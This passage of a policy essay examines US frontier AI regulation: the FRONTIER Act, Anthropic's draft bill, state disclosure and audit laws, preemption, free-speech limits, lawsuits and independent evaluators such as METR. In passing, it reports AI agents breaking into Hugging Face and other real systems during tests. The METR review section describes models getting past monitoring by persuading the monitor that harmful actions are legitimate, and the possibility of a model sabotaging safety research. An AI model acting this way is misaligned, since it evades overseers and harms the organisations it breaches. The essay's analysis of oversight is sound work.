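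The bill also applies only to incidents that happen outside testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the best-known incident of the summer. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends, and he will join the House Democratic leadership in January.

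OpenAI's blueprint would require every developer to submit a frontier model to CAISI before releasing it, which Lieu's bill does not. But CAISI could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement is therefore only as strong as CAISI's staffing. With too few testers, CAISI would run out of time and developers could release their models anyway.

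Congress could reverse that default and forbid release until CAISI had finished testing. A shortage of testers would then delay every model, including harmless ones. Under OpenAI's version, a shortage instead puts the public at risk, because models can be released before CAISI has finished testing them. A fair compromise would let CAISI extend the deadline once, with written reasons, for a model that had already shown a dangerous ability.

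### Model K under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the five, so it is the best one to apply to Model K, the invented model that wrote exploits for five flaws in a popular email server. Suppose Model K's developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, counting later fine-tuning, and belongs to the Act's top tier, which is for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

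The developer would not need permission to release Model K, but it would have to publish a safety framework and, by the day of release, a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risks. It would also have to hire an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the assessor would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

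The bill's standard for which safeguards are enough leaves a lot to judgement. Two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about classifiers that block 99 of every 100 requests for an exploit, because one values faster programming more highly. Commerce would have to write minimum requirements for the companies' frameworks within 180 days, and those might narrow the disagreement.

If the assessor thought that Model K posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend all or part of the model's use. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack through a popular email server could plausibly do that much damage, as NotPetya did. But "imminent" means only "present or impending", so the Secretary would have to decide whether five exploits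 behind imperfect classifiers were an impending disaster.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 June and the developer asks for a hearing on 3 June. Commerce must hold the hearing and decide by 3 July, and must show the developer all the information it relied on. The provisional order expires a week later unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. If the developer never asks for a hearing, the order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can go to court once there is a final order, and the court must expedite the case.

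This procedure would have improved on what happened in June. Anthropic would have received a written statement of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have had a copy within three days. The four House members who sent Lutnick their twelve questions would have had answers to some of them. But Fable 5 was unavailable for only 18 days, and under the FRONTIER Act an ordinary challenge to a suspension that short would probably never reach a judge.

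The bill also makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any restriction that bypassed it. But a future Secretary could send a letter like Lutnick's, which cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, and argue that it rested on export policy. A judge would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the reason.

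Another weakness is that the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods for judging such risks, although supporters of legislation want published rules. It requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for the assessment to apply. This gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish any, which would be easy to fix.

### Anthropic's bill and its critics

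Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could act. The company's preference for a judge is understandable after what happened to Fable 5. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments".

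Many safety advocates reacted angrily. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their objections and adds his own. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the conditions for blocking a model "an absurdly high bar". In his reading, Commerce would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to that explanation. Under the draft, the judge would also have to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, but the draft lists no considerations in favor of suspension.

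Charlie Bullock of LawAI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. But he said its emergency powers were weaker than the FRONTIER Act's and its rulemaking much weaker. He also gave the best argument for the draft, which is that emergency powers and rulemaking are the provisions a president could most easily abuse against a company he dislikes, so someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit them.

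Going to a judge first need not take long, because federal courts can issue temporary orders within days, sometimes hours. The burden of proof is the bigger obstacle, and on the public evidence Commerce would not have met it in June. People who think the shutdown was a mistake will see that as a reason to support the bill. But a law that requires proof of a billion-dollar disaster is little help if the proof is available only after the attack.

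A better rule might combine the two bills. Commerce could suspend a model for a week on its own authority and would then need a judge's approval to extend the suspension. That would leave time to deal with an emergency and would have put the Fable 5 order before a court by 19 June.

Anthropic's position has changed since the leak. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes independent safety tests and government authority to block models that fail them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also wants compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. The outline isn't yet a bill, but it appears to go well beyond a power to ask a judge for help in an emergency.

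Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want far more, and have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also stop work on advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Its threshold would be 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

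### What states already require

States have passed laws while Congress debates. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and risk assessments and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The bill was aimed only at companies with highly capable models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

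New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers. Illinois has gone further and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

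These are mainly disclosure laws. SB 53 can require a company to publish how it assesses a model, but the company still decides whether to release it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not the help that a model gives to a human attacker. The FRONTIER Act would cover such help if it contributed to a "cyber weapon" and was not publicly available.

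*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that became law match what the industry was already doing. So overriding these laws would reduce safety only slightly today, but it would stop states from passing stronger ones later.

### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them require more. The FRONTIER Act as introduced sets a ceiling for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still apply general laws, protect children and make rules for businesses that use AI.

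Technology companies want one set of rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the industry group CCIA, warned that differing requirements burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions and that most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

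The same group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that total covers AI of every kind. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists three state laws on frontier safety, and all three apply to companies that can afford lawyers. Schruers's point about small businesses is therefore much stronger for chatbots and hiring software than for the models in this dispute.

Opposition to a federal override of state AI laws crosses party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on those laws from a budget bill. This June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier safety bill had died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). At the December debate,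 Fiefia said that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

Anthropic has argued both for and against overriding state AI laws. In June it asked Congress not to block state laws without first passing a "rigorous" federal one (Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). Its October draft would override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The New York legislator Alex Bores argued that the draft was weaker than the company's own framework and in places weaker than existing state law. Calvin thinks the draft would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model. Anthropic told The Next Web that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

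Trahan has since changed her mind about the ceiling. Her outline of 19 November would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, although the full text isn't out. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

A federal floor is better for safety, but it needs a way to decide which of two laws is more protective. Suppose the federal law required reports on ten kinds of incident within a week, and a state required reports on six kinds within a day. Neither law is clearly more protective. Companies would want this settled before an incident, so the bill should name an official or court to decide.

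The President can't settle this by himself. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the task force still has to persuade judges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the President nor a federal agency can cancel state law without Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

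### What the Constitution allows

Congress can regulate products that companies sell across state lines, so it could almost certainly give an agency power over frontier models. Without new authority, an agency would have a much weaker legal basis for regulating them. In 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that a president's power to act must come from a statute or the Constitution. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance.

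A general power to approve AI models would surely be that significant, and nobody in Congress was thinking of chatbots when it passed the export law in 2018. Courts give the government more room on national security, so Commerce would probably win a case about a company that sent a model's weights to a foreign army. It would have a harder time defending a permit system for every strong model that Americans use at home.

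New authority from Congress would not settle whether a model is protected speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the export rules required a licence. A federal appeals panel in California sided with him in 1999, holding that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that the rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadlines or proper court review. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules, and the case ended without a final answer.

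Other courts have distinguished what code expresses from what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York accepted that code can be speech but upheld a judge's ban on publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The ban targeted the program's function, so the government had less to prove.

A model doesn't fit clearly into either case. Its billions of weights look more like a machine than an essay, because no one reads them to learn the developer's opinions. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and a ban on publishing them would come closest to Bernstein's case. Selling access to a hosted model looks more like providing a service. The model's answers are in words, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech in a case about a teenager's death.

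A law that targets working exploits therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, because it regulates what the output does. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a law that stopped models from discussing computer security.

Lawmakers can improve the odds with the safeguards that the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to prove that the First Amendment didn't protect a film and could hold it back only briefly before going to court, and the process had to allow a judge to rule promptly. For AI models, these safeguards suggest published criteria, a deadline after which the developer may release the model, and a quick hearing at which the government has the burden of proof. A judge could read classified evidence in private.

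Anthropic's draft comes closest to this, because the judge decides first. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary and sets deadlines, but judges can't hear ordinary claims until there is a final order. A developer could go to court earlier to argue that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether it could do so to argue that a particular order violated its right to speak. The current voluntary scheme has almost none of these safeguards, so the government has good reason to keep insisting that it isn't licensing.

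### Setting standards through lawsuits

Courts can also set standards without a new statute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case reaches trial, a court may have to decide what a careful developer would have done to contain agents while testing their hacking ability.

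A ruling of that kind would influence other developers, who would want to avoid being sued themselves. The state could also obtain internal documents that no transparency law requires OpenAI to publish. But a trial could take years, and a settlement might leave no public standard. A court also rules only on the conduct at issue in the case, so a judgment about how OpenAI contained its test agents would reveal little about whether OpenAI should have released Astra.

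Four days earlier, nonprofits including Public Citizen had filed a much broader suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the executives' own warnings about the danger, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports.

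This suit is less likely to succeed. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court has counted an organisation's diverted staff time as such a loss. A judge may also hesitate to use a general consumer law to halt a whole industry when Congress and the state legislature have both considered the subject and done much less.

Even so, the suits affect the argument over preemption. The FRONTIER Act leaves general laws in place, so a state could still sue over carelessness. If Calvin is right about Anthropic's draft, the draft would remove state courts' power to suspend a model, and only federal officials could ask for a suspension.

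### Slow laws, outdated rules and large firms

The most common objection to legislation is that Congress is too slow. It still hasn't passed a federal AI law, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed in September to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. Even with the Democrats' new majorities, any bill needs Republican votes, because their 56 senators are four short of the number needed to end a filibuster and neither chamber's majority is large enough to override a veto. The loss of Obernolte's support is therefore a serious problem for Trahan. A new bipartisan outline from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer may offer another route (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

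Putting a law into practice can take years. In 2022 Congress ordered companies to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If the FRONTIER Act became law in March 2027, the main regulations would be due around September, and the first compulsory frameworks and audits by March 2028. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos within a year, which is before either deadline.

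The Secretary could use the emergency power before the regulations are issued. For the law's first months, the government could therefore block releases without most of the published rules meant to guide those decisions. Congress could reduce this problem by writing a few interim criteria into the bill.

Rules can also go out of date. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the government update its definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Raising it protects small developers as computing gets cheaper. But better training methods could let someone build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Commerce would have no power to bring that model under the law, even if it could find many zero-days. Letting the agency lower the threshold, or cover any model that passes a published test of cyber ability, would fix this.

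Another worry is that the largest developers will shape the rules to suit themselves. Two of them have already drafted proposals. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act fall on companies that have spent at least $10 billion, which weakens the usual complaint that regulation crushes start-ups. A more realistic danger is that the rules will require very little. The bill requires developers to build "widely-accepted" industry practices into their frameworks, and the leading companies largely decide what those are. Public comment on draft regulations lets outsiders object, though companies usually have more staff to write comments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes federal standards, with the government checking compliance itself at first because a market of independent private auditors doesn't exist yet.

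A developer with friends in the administration could also encourage Commerce to keep a rival's model off the market. The best protection against that is to limit how long a block can last. To keep a block in place under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to make a new finding at least every 90 days, publish each renewal with any necessary redactions, and defend it in court if the rival sued.

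## The case for independent auditors and an industry regulator

The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed assessors from outside the company, and Anthropic's draft would rely on registered evaluators. Some people would build the whole system around such outsiders because they think developers and governments both have the wrong incentives. A developer earns money by releasing a model. The NSA may want to keep secret the flaws a model finds, and it answers to a White House that spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic. A specialist who works for neither could have the skill to test a model and no reason to rate it too favorably or hide the result.

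An independent auditor could have helped in the dispute over Fable 5. Almost all the public evidence about Amazon's jailbreak came from Anthropic or from a reader it had chosen. A team that both Anthropic and the Commerce Department had accepted in advance could have spent that weekend trying the method on harder targets. The two sides would then have had less room to disagree about what the model could do, though they might still have disagreed about how much risk to accept.

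Leading developers pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But the pledge is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

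How much an outside check is worth depends on who writes the standard, who pays, and what happens after a bad result. There are three main designs:

| | Voluntary review, as by METR | Audit required by law, as in Illinois | Self-regulatory organisation, as in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The developer makes its case, and the reviewer judges the evidence | The developer, on topics that the law lists | The industry body, with government approval |
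| Who pays | Varies: METR takes no money from AI companies, Accenture does | The developer hires the auditor | Member companies, through fees |
| What the checker sees | Whatever the contract allows | What it needs to check compliance, under rules in the law | Members' records, which they must hand over |
| What the public sees | Conclusions, often with redactions | A summary and a redacted report | The rules and most penalties |
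| What follows a failure | Bad publicity | Fines from the state | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

### Review by invitation

METR's access has varied widely between companies. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

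Anthropic went further in October. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes three levels of access the company now offers outside evaluators. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still remove certain kinds of information, but the evaluators can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. At the highest level, evaluators keep those rights and see roughly what an employee sees. Six METR staff have this access, along with company computers and desks.

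Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the design of its models. It also makes the final decision on whether information falls into a category it can remove. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. However, a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation.

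### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October METR published a review that it had agreed to write before the new terms existed. The review covered only the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report about misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of 15 July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe in this way was low.

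Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers changed some wording and improved their methods but did not change any conclusions.

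METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The low risk is therefore temporary, since the models keep improving. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a higher risk. For example, Anthropic had used a test of a model's ability to act covertly to estimate whether the model could get around the company's internal monitoring. As 春夏冬 explains, METR objected that the test missed some tricks, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models had since used such tricks in real incidents.

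The most useful part of the review concerned material the public could not see. The internal report contained examples of earlier worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that a model was more likely to be able to sabotage safety research. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items. Without the review, someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic and had no way of knowing it.

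But Jurkovic and colleagues had only a report to work from, so they couldn't check that Anthropic had listed every relevant incident or that its monitoring worked as described. One of their main recommendations was to have someone attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps. After an earlier review, METR had conceded that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its own methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

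Other reviewers have had more information. The research group SecureBio did a trial review of the biological and chemical section of Anthropic's February report. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months.

METR's other reviews suggest that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the evidence in the February report did not support its conclusion about automated research. METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of later evidence, including its own tests. By November METR had much deeper access, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed that the risk from automated research had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might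 already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider that can report such a finding is a check on a company that applies its own thresholds.

Greater access came with limits on what METR could publish, though. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public can't check the redacted evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

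None of these reviews dealt with misuse by hackers. Anthropic's August report covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. To review Fable 5's cyber classifiers in the same way, METR would need the records of attempted jailbreaks, the error rates on real users' requests, and the time Anthropic took to fix each gap. METR's reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find flaws in a developer's reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they could judge how well a safeguard withstands hackers.

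### Compulsory audits in Illinois

A developer can end a voluntary review, but Illinois will require annual audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

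The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by the technology supplier Carahsoft. MS Law Group says the auditor must determine whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are serious gaps. A summary and a redacted report must then be published within 30 days and also sent to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

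Suppose Model K's developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to find unknown flaws, and to add classifiers if the model finds more than ten in widely used software. Model K found two dozen in the email server. The auditor could read the test records, confirm that the classifiers were running on launch day and ask engineers what they did when one failed. If the developer had skipped the tests or launched without the classifiers, it would have broken the law, because developers must comply with their frameworks as well as publish them (DLA Piper, 2026).

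If the framework had set the limit at 100 flaws, Model K would have passed without any classifiers, and the auditor would have had little basis for a complaint. The law requires companies to keep their promises but lets them decide most of what to promise. A developer could even respond to the audits by making its promises vaguer, because a precise limit is easier to break. The law discourages this a little by requiring developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days and to justify it (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

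The fines are also small. For a company covered by the law, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. And a yearly audit will reach many models only after customers have used them for months, so it can't replace testing before release.

Even so, the audits should uncover broken promises that would otherwise come out only if an employee spoke up. Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a shift from making companies describe how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. The idea also has bipartisan support. In May 2026 Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, jointly proposed audits required by law. But both the FRONTIER Act as introduced and Anthropic's draft would override state audit rules, so Illinois's law may never take full effect.

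### A regulator that the industry runs

The usual model for a self-regulatory organisation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes detailed rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve. FINRA inspects its members, charges them fees, and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

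A similar body for AI could turn the industry's draft scale for jailbreaks into a rule. For example, it could require a developer to fix a jailbreak of a given severity within two days or switch off the affected feature. Its staff, rather than the developer, could choose the older models for the comparison. The body could pay engineers more than the government does and change a rule within weeks if the technology changed. All the members would fund it, so no developer would be paying its own examiner.

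The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August 2026 that Trump administration officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies that make state-of-the-art models. The order stalled, but it could not have created an equivalent of FINRA on its own. Brokers have to obey FINRA because Congress passed a law in 1938 that allowed such bodies and gave the SEC power over them. A president could encourage AI companies to form such an organisation, but would need Congress to stop non-members from selling their models. Competitors that agree to delay products also risk antitrust suits, which a statute could prevent.

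The government would also have to stay closely involved. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought the firm was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body can't put a company out of business without government review. An AI industry regulator that wanted to suspend Model K immediately would probably face the same problem.

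A bigger difference is the number of members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so few of its rules are aimed at any one of them. The Frontier Model Forum has six members that develop frontier models. In a group that small, everyone would know which company a proposed rule would hurt, and the companies with the most money and the best engineers would have the most influence. They might agree on weak rules, or on strict ones that their smaller rivals couldn't afford. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, and an AI regulator would need at least that much protection from industry influence.

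### What happened in other industries

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared how seven American systems for enforcing security standards have worked, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed earlier research.

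Companies often fail to meet security standards when nobody checks. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic protection for electronic records. The Pentagon let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked even multifactor authentication, the second check many people use to log in to a bank account. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. The precautions these organisations had promised were mostly well understood, so there is little reason to expect AI developers to do better with safeguards they are still inventing.

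Regulation of the electricity grid is the closest parallel to an industry regulator for AI. After a major blackout in 1965, power companies set up a body to write reliability standards, but it could not force anyone to follow them, and some companies didn't. A larger blackout followed in 2003, and Congress made the standards compulsory in 2005. The industry body still writes them, and a federal commission approves them.

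The payment card industry sets its own security rules without the government. Banks and card companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because one careless shop could cost all of them money through fraud. The rules are detailed, but researchers tested the scanning tools used to check compliance and found that some missed known flaws. As a result, assessors sometimes certified companies with serious weaknesses.

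Government regulators did not always do better. The Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. At one point, the health department had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

Mitch and colleagues applied these lessons to four options for AI companies:

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
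|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Voluntary certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are informed judgements. The researchers had too little public data on how well companies in the seven systems resisted attacks to say which approach worked best, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. Buchanan was one of the study's two peer reviewers, so the study and his proposal with Ball are not entirely independent support for audits.

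The study is also about protecting AI developers from spies, thieves and saboteurs, which resembles what auditors already do. An inspector can check who can copy Model K's weights and whether the company encrypts them, much as they would at a defence contractor. There is no comparable checklist for whether Model K's classifiers are good enough for release. Compulsory audits of developers' own security could therefore start fairly soon, while audits of release decisions would depend much more on the auditor's judgement.

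Regular inspections are feasible because there are so few frontier developers. A few dozen capable people could visit every one in the United States several times a year, whereas the health department could never inspect a million organisations.

### Paying the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason to judge that developer leniently. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved badly misleading accounts. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit.

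Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, has a similar weakness. In September Accenture agreed to put evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Tom's Guide notes that the two also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions are that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

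Anthropic agrees that the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from the government, but neither source exists yet. METR avoids the problem by taking no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence of its independence, although an evaluator that wanted to help the company could also criticise it on small points and agree on the large ones. Most experts in the field have worked with one another, so no evaluator will be free of such ties.

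A fund would remove most of the conflict of interest that comes from developers paying their own auditors, if every large developer had to pay into it and someone other than the developer chose the auditor. Illinois's law requires neither, and each company hires its own auditor. A company that didn't like this year's audit could look for a more lenient firm next year.

### Too few people, and secrets they can't see

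The start date in Illinois gives auditors about a year and a half to build the expertise they need, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Many people who could do the work already have better-paid jobs at the companies they would audit.

Confidentiality makes the shortage worse. Anthropic requires METR to keep the six people with employee-like access apart from the rest of its staff, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects trade secrets, but it means METR can't easily send the same experts to OpenAI the following month. The shortage also concentrates power, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

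A shortage of auditors does the most damage if developers cannot proceed without an audit. The federal government's approval scheme for cloud services was so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved. It would be safer to require audits first from the few developers with the strongest models, then from more companies as the number of trained auditors grows.

Private auditors also can't see classified intelligence, so they wouldn't learn that a foreign service was already using two of the flaws Model K found. The Federation of American Scientists wants to bring in federally funded research centres, which could run the classified tests while a private auditor checked the company's safeguards and promises. The public would still learn much more than it does now, because it would get a full account of the safeguards, though not of the classified tests.

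### Who checks the evaluators

Evaluators often work with powerful models that have their safeguards switched off, so a careless evaluator can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses four cases in which the company's models got into real organisations' systems during tests that a single outside partner had built. Such incidents are a good reason to require evaluators to meet minimum standards of security and competence. Congress took a similar step after the Enron scandal, when it set up a board to register and inspect the accountants who audit public companies.

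But under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would need a licence from the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5 and could also revoke their licences. An assessor that believed the restriction was baseless might hesitate to say so if its business depended on Commerce's approval. The government has already told one tester, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments.

A licence makes most sense for evaluators whose findings have legal consequences, such as an assessor whose warning could lead to the suspension of Model K. Licence conditions should cover security, skill and conflicts of interest, but not the evaluator's conclusions. An evaluator that loses its licence should be able to challenge the decision in court. Groups such as METR should remain free to publish reviews without a licence, because a developer or an agency could more easily ignore a problem if only licensed evaluators could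 report it.

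## The case against controlling releases

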